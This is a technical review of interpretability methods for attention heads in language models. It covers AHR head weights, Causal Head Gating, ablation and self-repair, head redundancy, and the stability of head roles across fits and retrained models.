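AHR's head weights are easier to interpret than the numbers in these other methods because each weight only scales its head's output. Oikarinen and colleagues used the weights to look for the heads responsible for in-context learning. In Llama-3.2-1B, they found two heads that training strengthened on all four datasets they compared. Those heads affect accuracy, but the experiments do not show that the heads help the model learn from its examples, and several other explanations fit the results.

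### What the slope measures

Every weight starts at zero, so training begins with the slope of the loss at that point. Let $u_t$ be the residual stream at token $t$ just after the attention layer. Raising $\beta_m$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ adds $\varepsilon\, h_m(z)_t$ to the stream at each token, so by the chain rule

$$\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta_m}\right|_{\beta=0} = \sum_t \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_t}\cdot h_m(z)_t .$$

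The gradient $\partial L/\partial u_t$ points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and it includes the effects on later layers. If the head's output points the opposite way, the slope is negative, so strengthening the head lowers the loss.

In their pruning study, Michel and colleagues ranked heads by almost the same quantity. They multiplied each head's output by a mask $\xi_m$, which is 1 in the intact model, and defined the head's importance as

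$$I_m = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_m}\right| .$$

Since $\xi_m$ plays the same role as $1+\beta_m$, the derivative is identical. The only difference is that Michel and colleagues take its absolute value for each text before averaging. They found this crucial, because otherwise the slopes from texts on which a head helps cancel those from texts on which it hurts. These slopes do cancel in AHR, which keeps the sign because it determines which way to move the weight. Suppose a head has a slope of −0.26 on one film review and +0.20 on another. Its importance score is 0.23, but its average slope is only −0.03, which gives little reason to change the head's weight in AHR.

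*Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) applied this importance score to a model with 66 billion parameters. The method is attractive for large models because it scores all heads with one forward and one backward pass over the data. But the score cannot show whether a head helps or hurts performance.

The slope also gives a rough estimate of the effect of ablating a head. Ablation sets $\beta_m$ to −1, so if the loss were linear in $\beta_m$, it would change by minus the slope. The loss is rarely linear over such a distance. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared similar estimates with the results of actual patching. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the real effects and were typically about twice as large. *AtP* (2024) describes components that such estimates miss because their direct effect on the output and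 their effect through later layers cancel in the gradient. Even an indispensable head can have a slope of zero, if its strength is already optimal.

### Why the final weight is not a measure of importance

Training weakens the relationship between the weights and their initial slopes. As with SITE's mixing values, the optimiser at first moves every weight about equally far per step, whether its slope is steep or shallow. In the main experiments, cross-validation set the learning rate and the number of steps, from 0 to 200, separately for each random seed. The same head can therefore get a larger weight in one run than in another just because the run was longer.

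The L1 penalty has a less obvious effect. If training continues until the weights settle, every head with a nonzero weight satisfies

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta_m} = -\lambda\,\operatorname{sign}(\beta_m).$$

All changed heads then have slopes of the same size, $\lambda$. A head's weight shows how far it had to move to reach that slope, which is not the same as how much the head matters.

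Suppose a model gives the right label a score of −0.1, and so a probability $p$ of 47.5%, and we train the weight of a single head, which adds $e$ to this score for each unit of weight. The slope of the loss is $-(1-p)e$, so with $\lambda$ at 0.2 the weight stops growing when $(1-p)e$ falls to 0.2. The final weight is 1.01 for a head with an $e$ of 0.5, 1.49 for an $e$ of 1, and 1.15 for an $e$ of 2. The last head has four times the effect of the first per unit of weight, but almost the same weight.

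A head's weight also depends on the other heads. If two heads write the same vector, only the sum of their weights affects the answer. The L1 penalty is the same for weights of 0.4 and 0 as for 0.2 and 0.2, while an L2 penalty favours the equal split. A weight near zero therefore shows very little about a head, because another head may have had the same effect. A positive weight does show that strengthening the head lowered the training loss, given the other weights.

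### Which heads change in Llama-3.2-1B

Oikarinen and colleagues first varied the L1 penalty between 0 and 0.05 to control how many heads change. On phishing addresses, this produced the gains of about two points from one head and four from five. The untrained model scored 70.9% with ten examples in its prompt. The standard version of AHR, which uses an L2 penalty and can change all 512 heads, reached 84.0%, also with 100 training examples. Five heads therefore supply a little under a third of the full gain. Retraining them without the L1 penalty might increase that share, because the penalty also limits the weights of the heads it keeps.

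To compare tasks, the researchers trained AHR on film reviews, news topics, emotions and phishing addresses. For each task, they used 100 examples, five penalties and ten seeds, and averaged the weights. Most heads that changed did so for only one task. The exceptions were heads 14 and 3 of layer 15 (L15H14 and L15H3), which received large positive weights on all four tasks.

Oikarinen and colleagues then set the weights of these two heads by hand and left all the others at zero. The table also includes AHR's results on the same four datasets for comparison.

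| Llama-3.2-1B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both heads switched off ($\beta=-1$) | 66.81% |
| Original model, ten examples in the prompt | 70.68% |
| Both heads doubled ($\beta=1$) | 71.67% |
| AHR, trained on 10 examples | 74.21% |
| AHR, trained on 100 examples | 81.39% |

Doubling the two heads raises accuracy by one point, less than a tenth of what AHR gains with 100 examples. This is also smaller than the uncertainty in the original model's average, which is roughly 1.3 points because accuracy depends on which examples are in the prompt. Testing every setting on the same prompts would remove much of this noise.

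The loss from switching the heads off is clearer. Guessing evenly among the labels would score 35.4% on average. The original model scores about 35 points higher, and it loses 3.9 of those points without the two heads. That is a large loss for two heads out of 512, but the model keeps most of its ability.

### Missing controls

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that the two heads may play a role similar to induction heads, and take the experiment as support for their importance in in-context learning generally. But they report no results for other heads, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. Any head in the last layer writes almost directly to the output, and switching off two of them might often lower the score by a few points. The 30 other heads in layer 15 form 435 pairs that could be used for comparison.

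*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* doubled the output of three heads in Qwen3-4B that attend to examples of the same class as the question, and tested the effect on prompts not used to choose the heads. The log-probability margin between the right and wrong labels rose by 0.40 nats with rare words as labels and by 0.25 with made-up words such as "foo". In the control, doubling the output of three random heads raised the margin by 0.04 and 0.03 nats, respectively.

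In the same experiment, ablating 17 other heads of the same kind lowered the margin by 0.89 and 0.50 nats. Multiplying the three remaining heads by four recovered about half of the first loss and little of the second, and multiplying them by eight made things worse. Strengthening a few heads can thus improve a model's answers even when the ability depends on many, so the improvement doesn't show that those few heads are the mechanism.

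Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the two heads on the datasets used to select them. Some improvement was likely there, because training had raised these heads' weights to make the right labels more likely on those tasks. Their other two datasets, toxic statements and jailbreaks, were not used in the selection and would make a fairer test. Yin and Steinhardt kept the selection and test data separate for FV heads.

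The paper also gives no induction or FV scores for the two heads. Their position makes it uncertain whether they are either type, since induction heads usually lie in the early-middle layers and FV heads a little deeper. If layers are counted from zero, as they usually are, layer 15 is the last of Llama-3.2-1B's 16 layers, so these heads cannot start a task for later heads to carry out, as a function vector does. They could still copy a label or make some labels more likely.

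### The phishing head

L14H11 was the only head whose weight training raised substantially for phishing addresses but not for the other tasks. Oikarinen and colleagues plotted its attention from the final token. On phishing prompts, the head attends only to the word "Phishing", whether the address is phishing or legitimate. On the other tasks, its attention has no clear pattern. They believe the head specialises in detecting phishing-related inputs.

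L14H11's attention suggests a different explanation. At the final token, the head adds a weighted sum of information from the tokens it attends to, which here are the "Phishing" labels. These labels come before the address to be classified, so their vectors cannot contain information about it. Only the attention weights can depend on the address. If the weights are the same for every address, the head's output is too. Scaling that output would then shift the model's preference for one label by a fixed amount, which means L14H11 would be correcting a bias rather than detecting phishing.

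Training can strengthen such a head. Suppose it adds 0.5 to the score for "Phishing" on every address, and the model gives the right label a probability of 60% on phishing addresses and 90% on legitimate ones. The slope for the head's weight is then −0.4 × 0.5 = −0.20 on phishing addresses and +0.1 × 0.5 = +0.05 on legitimate ones. With equal numbers of each, the average is −0.075, so AHR strengthens the head even though its output doesn't distinguish the two kinds of address.

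A simple test would be to keep the head's weight fixed and add a constant to the logit of "Phishing". If this improves accuracy as much as raising the head's weight does, the head is only correcting a bias. It could still be a detector if it attends somewhat more strongly to the label for phishing addresses, which a plot of a few examples might not show.

Other researchers have found heads with fixed preferences. In *UniBias*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024) classed a head as biased if its output bears on the labels, favours some of them, and barely changes from one input to another. They gave Llama 2 7B one positive and one negative film review as examples. One head always attended more to whichever example came last. Another head in the same layer usually attended more to the example with the right label for the review being classified. Choosing the label that this head attended to more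 would have classified 35 of 40 reviews correctly.

Zhou and colleagues improved few-shot accuracy by switching off biased heads and parts of MLPs, whereas AHR strengthened L14H11. Both approaches can work because a head's preference may add to the model's overall bias or offset it. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) traces such biases to the label names, the prompt's examples and format, and words typical of the task's texts.

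Attention to labels doesn't by itself show what a head does, because Todd and colleagues found it in FV heads and Wang found it in a head that works against the right answer. In the smallest Pythia model that Wang studied, almost all of that head's harmful contribution came from the example labels. When Wang kept the head's attention fixed but shuffled the information it read from each position, 52% to 82% of the harmful contribution disappeared, depending on the task. The same procedure could show whether L14H11 depends on what the "Phishing" labels contain.

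### Other explanations for the two shared heads

The four tasks have different labels, so a fixed preference for one label cannot explain L15H14 and L15H3, but other explanations are harder to rule out.

The two heads may reflect what the model learned in pretraining rather than information from the examples. The instruction names the possible labels, and a model can often classify a positive review correctly without any examples. AHR rewards any head that makes "Positive" more likely for such a review, whether or not the head uses the examples. If switching the two heads off lowers accuracy just as much when the prompt contains no examples, they contribute little to in-context learning.

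They may also raise the logits of all the possible labels, which Yang and colleagues call task recognition. In their models, the heads that do this lie deeper than those that choose between labels, attend more to the examples' labels, and vary less from one dataset to another. L15H14 and L15H3 fit this description well, since they are late in the model and play a role on all four tasks. Such heads would also lower the training loss, especially on the first answer in each prompt, where the prompt has no earlier label. They would raise accuracy only where the model would otherwise not have answered with a label.

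Another possibility is that the two heads copy labels from the examples. *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) proposes that certain deep heads compare the question with each example and make the labels of similar examples more likely. This is a narrow form of learning from examples, since it cannot help with a task such as naming capitals, where the answer does not appear in the prompt. The method in *Label Words are Anchors* (2023) could test this explanation. It multiplies only a head's attention from the final token to each label by a learned factor, whereas AHR scales the head's whole output. If applying it to the two heads gives the same gain as doubling their output, the gain comes from the labels.

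Finally, the heads may correct for the order of the examples. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* identifies 24 heads in Qwen3-4B that work against the most recent label. Ablating them nearly tripled the average margin but left the model biased towards whichever label came last. This correction is useful on any dataset, so AHR might strengthen it on all four.

| If the two heads mainly… | Switching them off should… |
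|---|---|
| apply the rule that the examples show | lower accuracy only when the prompt has examples, with most answers still valid labels |
| express what the model already knew | lower accuracy about as much without examples |
| promote the possible labels | produce more answers that are not labels, even if the examples have random labels |
| copy labels from the examples | have little effect on tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt |
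| correct for the order of the examples | make the answer depend more on which label came last |

The most informative single test would be to exchange the labels, so that the examples call good reviews "Negative" and bad ones "Positive". In Oikarinen and colleagues' experiments, the examples and the meanings of the labels always agree, so a head that follows one looks the same as a head that follows the other. Let $M$ be the margin in favour of the label that the examples support. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* measures it with natural and with exchanged labels and divides it into two parts:

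$$R = \frac{M_{\text{natural}} + M_{\text{exchanged}}}{2}, \qquad P = \frac{M_{\text{natural}} - M_{\text{exchanged}}}{2}.$$

$R$ is the part that follows the examples, and $P$ is the part that follows the meaning of the words. In three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, including Llama-3.2-3B, the two were similar in size, with $R$ at 2.7 to 2.9 nats and $P$ at 2.2 to 2.7 nats.

Suppose the margins in Llama-3.2-1B were 5.0 with natural labels and 0.4 with exchanged ones, so $R$ was 2.7 and $P$ was 2.3. If switching off L15H14 and L15H3 lowered the margins to 4.2 and −0.4, $R$ would fall to 1.9 and $P$ would stay the same, so the heads would be helping the model follow its examples. If the margins instead became 4.2 and 1.2, $R$ would stay at 2.7 and $P$ would fall to 1.5, so the heads would be contributing the label words' existing meanings. Accuracy with natural labels could fall by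 the same amount in both cases, despite the heads' different roles.

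## How can the heads a task needs be told from those it merely tolerates?

Exchanging the labels is a good test for one or two heads that a researcher already suspects. Sorting all the heads in a model by their trained numbers is harder because, as with SITE's mixing values, a head with a high number may be one the task needs or one that makes no difference. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) separates these cases by giving every head a gate between 0 and 1 and fitting the gates twice, once under slight pressure to open and once under slight pressure to close. If a gate opens in the first fit and closes in the second, its head makes little difference to the task.

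### Fitting the gates twice

Causal Head Gating (CHG) multiplies the output of head $m$ by a gate $G_m$, in the same place where AHR puts the factor $1+\beta_m$. A gate cannot exceed 1, so CHG can weaken a head but not strengthen it. The model's own parameters stay frozen. For prompts $x$ with target texts $y$, the loss is

$$L(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x;\, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_m \log\frac{G_m}{1-G_m}.$$

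The first term favours gates that make the target text likely. The second pushes every gate towards 1 if $\lambda$ is positive and towards 0 if it is negative. The fit has three stages:

1. Set $\lambda$ to zero and train the gates on the task alone.
2. Continue from there with a positive $\lambda$. The resulting gates are $G^+$.
3. Return to the result of stage 1 and continue with a negative $\lambda$. The resulting gates are $G^-$.

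Since both later stages start from the same gates, a difference between $G^+$ and $G^-$ should reflect the pressure and not the starting point. The log-odds in the second term are clipped, so the pressure stops once a gate is almost fully open or closed. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original limit of ±4, which corresponds to gates of 0.982 and 0.018.

For pruning, it is enough to penalise gates only for staying open, as Voita and colleagues did. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) describes a similar search for heads that a task can spare, in which every gate starts at about 0.99. But heads that hurt performance and heads that do nothing both end up with closed gates, so a closed gate alone doesn't distinguish them.

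### Three heads, worked through

Training adjusts a gate's log-odds, and a small change in the log-odds moves the gate by $G(1-G)$ times as much. Suppose that opening a head's gate fully lowers the task loss by $s$, in proportion to how far it opens. With a closing pressure of 0.1, the gate settles where the two forces balance:

$$s\,G(1-G) = 0.1.$$

$G(1-G)$ is never larger than 0.25, so a head with an $s$ below 0.4 cannot resist, and its gate closes. With an $s$ of 1, the gate holds at 0.89. A harmful head behaves the same way in reverse, and its gate stays low when the pressure is to open. Here are three invented heads with their approximate gates and the scores that Nam and colleagues compute from them:

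| Head | Effect of opening its gate on the loss | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Facilitation, $G^-$ | Interference, $1-G^+$ | Irrelevance, $G^+(1-G^-)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lowers it by 1 | 0.99 | 0.89 | **0.89** | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| B | Raises it by 1 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.01 | **0.89** | 0.11 |
| C | Lowers it by 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | **0.96** |

Head A is facilitating, B is interfering and C is irrelevant. C does help a little, but too weakly to keep its gate from following the pressure. "Irrelevant" therefore means that a head's effect is below a threshold set by $\lambda$, and more heads would count as irrelevant with a larger $\lambda$.

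Anyone using the method should check which definitions a work follows. The text of *Causal Head Gating* gives the irrelevance score as $G^-(1-G^+)$, which would be almost zero for the irrelevant head C. The formula in the paper's table of classes, $G^+(1-G^-)$, must therefore be the intended one. The documentation of the accompanying software, PyPI's *Causal Head Gating (CHG)*, swaps the interfering and irrelevant classes. It calls a head interfering if its gate follows the pressure, like C's, and irrelevant if its gate stays closed both times, like B's.

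The same exchange appears in the formal definition in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) switch off heads to make models less confident in wrong answers. Their candidates for removal include heads that do not support confident right answers. They rank candidates by the larger of the two gates and switch off only the top few, usually six to eight. Head C would therefore rank near the top, while B, the harmful head, would rank last.

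### Do the classes predict the effect of ablation?

Nam and colleagues fitted gates for four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, one of them instruction-tuned. The tasks were questions about syntax, commonsense questions and mathematics problems with written solutions. They repeated the fit with ten random seeds for each combination of model and task.

They then ranked the heads by each score and went down each ranking, comparing the model's performance with each head's gate at 1 and at 0. All the other gates began at their $G^+$ values. Switching off facilitating heads made the target text less likely, and switching off irrelevant heads changed little. Switching off interfering heads made the target text more likely until no interfering heads were left.

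This confirms that the scores have the right signs, but it is a fairly easy test. The comparison starts from the gates that produced the interference and irrelevance scores, which already turn off many harmful heads. A head that hurts performance in that setting may be useful in the intact model, where different heads are active.

On average, about a quarter of heads were facilitating for syntax and commonsense, but more than half were for mathematics.

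| Task | Facilitating | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 25.6% | 63.0% |
| Commonsense | 27.4% | 64.6% |
| Mathematics | 52.6% | 39.0% |

The share is probably higher for mathematics because the target text is a written solution. To make it likely, a model has to predict English sentences and mathematical notation as well as the reasoning, and a head that helps with any of these counts as facilitating. CHG can handle such texts because it needs only prompts and targets, whereas patching needs pairs of prompts that differ in a controlled way. However, CHG scores don't show whether a head helps with the English, the notation or the reasoning.

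Nam and colleagues report that the scores are distributed almost identically in all four models, with an average correlation of 99.2%. Because the models have different numbers of heads, from 512 to 1,024, the heads cannot be matched one to one, and the comparison can only be of how many heads score high or low. It does not show that particular heads have the same roles in different models.

### Different heads in different fits

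A head's class often changed when Nam and colleagues repeated a fit on the same model and task. The ranges in the table cover the four models.

| Task | Facilitating in all ten fits | Facilitating at least once | Interfering in all ten fits | Interfering at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% | 0–0.2% | 51–59% |
| Commonsense | 3.0–18.7% | 57–75% | 0–0.6% | 22–56% |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3% | 74–81% | 0.1–1.3% | 14–47% |

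For syntax, a single fit labels about a quarter of heads as facilitating, but at most 1.5% of heads keep that label in all ten fits. The selection is still not arbitrary. If each fit picked a quarter of the heads at random, about 95% would be labelled facilitating at least once in ten fits, but Nam and colleagues found only 68 to 73%. The labels are more stable for mathematics, where at least 18% of heads are facilitating in every fit, compared with the 0.2% expected if each fit picked about half the heads at random.

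Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several different sets of heads, each sufficient for the task. Suppose two heads do the same job and the task needs only one of them. A fit that is pushed to close gates can keep either head and drop the other, and small differences at the start may decide which. Over ten fits, each head would be facilitating in some and irrelevant in others. On this reading, a high score in one fit shows that a head belongs to a sufficient set, and only a high score in every fit suggests that the task requires it.

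But interchangeable heads cannot explain everything in the table. For syntax, the shares of heads that were facilitating at least once and interfering at least once add up to more than 119% in every model, so at least 19% of heads must have been in both classes at some point. If a head were merely spare, it would become irrelevant rather than interfering. Nam and colleagues suggest that whether a head helps or hurts depends on which other heads are active, much as a correction is useful only if there is an error to correct. Some of the changes may also be fitting noise, especially for heads whose effect is near the threshold.

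Other evidence supports the idea that several different sets can each be sufficient for a task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for small sets of connections between components that can complete the Mary-and-John sentences on their own. After finding one set, they searched again with a penalty on reusing its connections. The two sets contained 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each less than 4% of the total, and shared only 96. With all other connections set to zero, each set chose the right name every time.

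A set of components that can do the task alone may still fail when other components are active. When Chen and colleagues removed the first set and kept the rest of the network, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names, even though what remained included 93% of the second set, which scored 100% by itself. The search explicitly favoured sets whose removal breaks the task, so this case is not typical, but it shows how much a component's usefulness can depend on which other components are active.

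Fitting fewer gates gives steadier results. Nguyen and colleagues used the two-way fit to study what determines whether ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters answer a question or respond that they do not know. They first selected 72 to 87 promising heads and MLPs per model and left all other components fully on. About 80% of the final gates were below 0.1 or above 0.9. They accepted a component's role only if it was the same in at least eight of ten seeds, which left 2% to 12% of each model's components.

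Part of this stability comes from the filter, which discards whatever varies, and part may come from the selection, since a fit cannot replace one head with another that has no gate. The result shows only which of the selected components matter while the rest of the model works normally. That may be more useful than a broader result to someone who wants to edit an intact model.

### Agreement with patching

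To compare CHG with activation patching, Nam and colleagues used six of the tasks that Todd and colleagues had used to find FV heads, such as giving opposites or translating words into French. They selected the heads in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct whose patching effect was more than three standard deviations above the average. These heads had much higher facilitation scores than the others ($p < 10^{-8}$). The same was true of heads that patching had linked to continuing patterns such as ABA and ABB ($p < 10^{-15}$).

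Because a needed head can look irrelevant when a fit settles on a different set of heads, the comparison uses each head's highest facilitation score over ten fits, or 20 for the patterns. This measure is generous, since on syntax about 70% of all heads score at least 0.5 in at least one of ten fits. The comparison shows that CHG usually finds the heads that patching finds, but not that a head with a high facilitation score would also stand out under patching.

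### Separating examples from instructions

To answer a few-shot prompt about opposites, a model has to infer the task from the examples and then produce an opposite. CHG marks the heads for both steps as facilitating, without separating them. Nam and colleagues therefore developed a contrastive version, which looks for gates that preserve the model's ability to do a task presented in one format but disable it in another. One format contained ten solved examples, and the other contained an instruction, such as "Given an input word, generate the word with opposite meaning", and a single example.

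The contrastive loss rewards right answers in the format to keep and penalises them in the format to remove:

$$L_{\text{contrast}} = -\sum_{\text{keep}} \log P(y \mid x;\, G) + \sum_{\text{remove}} \log P(y \mid x;\, G) - \lambda \sum_m \log\frac{G_m}{1-G_m}, \qquad \lambda < 0.$$

Nam and colleagues write this loss as the difference between two complete CHG losses. The two penalties would then cancel, so they presumably meant to count the penalty only once. Minimising the loss should close heads that only the other format needs but leave on those that both formats need, because closing a shared head would hurt the format we want to keep.

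They fitted the gates on five of the six tasks and tested them on the sixth, in both directions. The format to be removed collapsed on the held-out task, with accuracy on ten-example prompts falling to zero. The other format survived in about half the cases:

| Held-out task | Do instructions survive when examples are disabled? | Do examples survive when instructions are disabled? |
|---|---|---|
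| Opposites | No | No |
| Capitalising words | No | Yes |
| Capitals of countries | Yes | No |
| English to French | Yes | Yes |
| Present to past tense | Yes | Yes |
| Singular to plural | No | Yes |

The results can be uneven, as they were for plurals. Without gates, accuracy was 98% with either examples or instructions. Gates meant to preserve performance with examples and disable it with instructions lowered accuracy to 92% with examples and to zero with instructions. The opposite gates lowered accuracy to zero with examples, but also to 21% with instructions, the format they were meant to preserve.

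The transfer to new tasks is the most informative result. Gates fitted without any translation prompts still disabled translation from examples and left translation from instructions working, so some of the heads involved must serve the format rather than a particular task. Gates fitted for the opposite purpose had the opposite effect, which makes this a double dissociation, an idea Li and colleagues borrowed from neuroscience. But the dissociation is clear for only two of the six tasks. In the other four, probably either the two formats share heads that the gates cannot close without damage, or the gates closed heads that the sixth task needed but the five training tasks did not.

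Disabling this format may also not amount to disabling in-context learning as a whole. The instruction prompts still contained one solved example, so the experiment compares ten examples and no instruction with one example and an instruction. The loss also sets no limit on how unlikely the right answers can become in the format being removed, so it rewards any gates that spoil those answers. These include gates that leave the model's grasp of the task intact but disrupt its output whenever a prompt contains ten question-and-answer pairs.

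A prompt with both the instruction and ten examples could distinguish between these explanations. The instruction should restore the correct answers if the gates only prevent the model from inferring the task from examples, but not if they disrupt the output for any prompt in that format.

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) used patching on about 50 simple tasks and reached a similar conclusion. They extended the FV method to instructions by replacing the instruction with uninformative text, where the original method shuffles the examples. The 20 highest-scoring heads for examples and the 20 for instructions had seven heads in common in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. Two random sets of 20 would share less than one head on average, so the two mechanisms overlap well beyond chance but are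 mostly distinct.

The overlap is also lopsided. When Davidson and colleagues built function vectors, combining heads chosen for instructions with average outputs from examples usually worked better than the reverse. This suggests that heads that matter for instructions play a minor part in learning from examples, while the main heads for examples are less useful for instructions. Nam and colleagues' results give no sign that disabling instructions does more damage than disabling examples, although the asymmetry might suggest it would. However, those results cover only six tasks, and the loss function used protects heads that both formats need.

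The distinction matters for AHR because its training prompts contain both an instruction and solved examples. The two heads it strengthened on all four datasets in Llama-3.2-1B could be helping the model use either the instruction or the examples. A contrastive fit on that model would give a first indication of which, provided the two heads keep the same role across seeds.

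## How far can such readings be trusted?

A head can look necessary in one gate fit and irrelevant in the next, even if only the random seed differs. Head weights and ablations also have weaknesses. These methods generally support claims about groups of heads better than claims about single heads, and claims about one model on one kind of prompt better than claims about language models as a whole.

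### Two heads with the same output

When two heads write the same vector, the training loss fixes only the sum of their AHR weights, and an L1 penalty is the same for any split between two weights of the same sign. Near-duplicates are more realistic and make the problem worse. Let the first head write $h(z)$ and the second $1.05\,h(z)$, and suppose the best fit to the examples requires $\beta_1 + 1.05\,\beta_2 = 0.6$. If training continues until the weights settle, an L1 penalty puts all the weight on the stronger head, giving weights of 0 and 0.57. An L2 penalty gives 0.29 and 0.30. Under L1, a 5% difference in strength determines which head looks important. Averaging over seeds, as Oikarinen and colleagues did, does not help if the same head gets the weight every time. A head with a weight of zero also still runs at its original strength. In the original model, ablating the first head would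 remove almost as much as ablating the second.

A backup head is even harder to detect, because it may do nothing until another head fails. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head by its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone. AHR starts from slopes, which are measurements of this kind.

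Redundancy is less of a problem for conclusions about what a whole set of components does. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched five Pythia models for the connections that copy a repeated sequence. They ran 75 searches, varying how common the tokens were and repeating each search three times. The searches returned different connections, but those found with one kind of token generally worked for the others too. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions kept at least 99% of the full circuit's performance.

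Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating a search and keeping the connections that most runs select. But if two heads are interchangeable and each appears in half of the runs, a majority vote may discard both, even though the task needs one of them. Testing each component both by corrupting it and by restoring it may help. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) reports that searches combining the two tests varied less between random seeds.

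### When other components make up the loss

Ablation measures what the model loses without a head, but it can understate the head's contribution because later components often make up part of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied it in a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing the output of a whole attention layer with its output from other prompts. In one example, removing layer 18 made layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

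Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same for single heads on ordinary text. They compared the change in the right token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, which is what the head itself adds to that logit:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\,\text{logit} - \Delta\,\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head adds 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed partial repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. Part of the repair occurs because a model rescales the final residual stream to a standard size before computing the logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate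 that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect.

Self-repair can change the order of an importance ranking. Suppose head A adds 0.5 to a logit and later components make up 70% of the loss when A is removed, while head B adds 0.3 and nothing makes up for its removal. Ablation would then show an effect of 0.15 for A and 0.3 for B. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few heads matter so much more than the rest that partial repair seldom changes which ones stand out, though it can affect borderline cases. They also observed informally that induction heads and previous-token heads do not seem to undergo repair.

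Whether ablation misstates a head's contribution depends on how the repair works. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit, and a later component that reads the head's output adds $-0.7x$. Ablating the head removes both, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. No other component has replaced the head, and $0.3x$ is its actual net contribution. But if a backup component becomes active only when the head is ablated, the intact model gets its answer from the head, and ablation understates the head's contribution.

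Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is generally of the first kind. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons responsible for just over half of the model's judgement of whether a statement is true. They then moved these neurons step by step from their normal value ($\lambda = 1$) to their value on the opposite statement ($\lambda = -1$), and measured the contribution of each later component $r$. It was close to a straight line:

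$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda.$$

Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the results at two values in between, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. A backup that switches on only after a failure would instead stay flat at first and then rise. Of 81 later components, 52 had a negative $\gamma_r$, so they oppose the signal even in the intact model. If AHR strengthens a head that has such opponents, they would presumably offset part of the boost. Ahmad and colleagues did not test values of $\lambda$ above 1, the closest equivalent to strengthening.

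Their claim that this single mechanism explains self-repair goes further than the evidence. They chose components whose outputs favour or suppress words for truth and falsehood. In GPT-2 small, three of the ten heads they could test on the Mary-and-John task did not fit the line. According to *Copy Suppression*, the two heads in that model that lower the scores of names account for 39% of the repair after the Name Mover Heads are ablated, which leaves most of it to other components.

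Gong and colleagues offer a practical way to find backups. They tested it on the Mary-and-John circuit, whose backup heads were already known. For every head $u$ outside the set $S$ of Name Mover Heads, they measured how much more it matters once $S$ is missing:

$$\text{growth}_u = \text{effect of ablating } u \text{ without } S \;-\; \text{effect of ablating } u \text{ with } S \text{ present}.$$

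Ranking heads by this growth placed a known backup ahead of a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed from the intact model. Removing three other heads instead did similar damage but lowered the first figure to 40%, so the method responds to which heads are missing, not just to the amount of damage.

Not every function has a compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that after the circuit for animacy was removed from four models, a second search with the same method found no strong replacement. A backup spread over many components could still exist. How much self-repair hides also depends on a head's position in the network. If L15H14 and L15H3 are in the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B, only the last MLP and the final rescaling can compensate for their removal, so self-repair probably hides less of their effect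 than it would for heads in the middle.

### Retrained models and reordered prompts

Two copies of a model that start from different random parameters can perform equally well with different heads. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured how different they are. They trained 26 GPT-style designs with 2 to 12 layers and at most 124 million parameters, most of them 50 times and the largest five times. For each head $h$ in one copy, they looked for the head in the same layer of every other copy with the most similar attention pattern:

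$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n}\;\max_{h'}\;\operatorname{avg}_p\,\cos\left(A_h(p),\, A^{(n)}_{h'}(p)\right).$$

Here $N$ is the number of copies, $p$ runs over 100 prompts, and $h'$ runs over the heads in that layer of copy $n$. In a model with eight layers, the average score was about 1.0 in the first layer but only 0.70 in the fifth. Even 0.70 may overstate how closely the heads match, because attention weights are never negative and the score takes the best match among several candidates.

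In the deeper models, the middle layers were the least stable, and those are the layers where researchers tend to find FV heads. Stability also fell as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, and a prompt with ten solved examples is usually longer than 50. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps parameters from growing too large, made heads considerably more stable without reducing performance. The residual stream appeared much more stable than the heads, although Bali and colleagues used a different measure of similarity for it. They also compared heads only by where the heads attend, so two heads that match may still produce different outputs.

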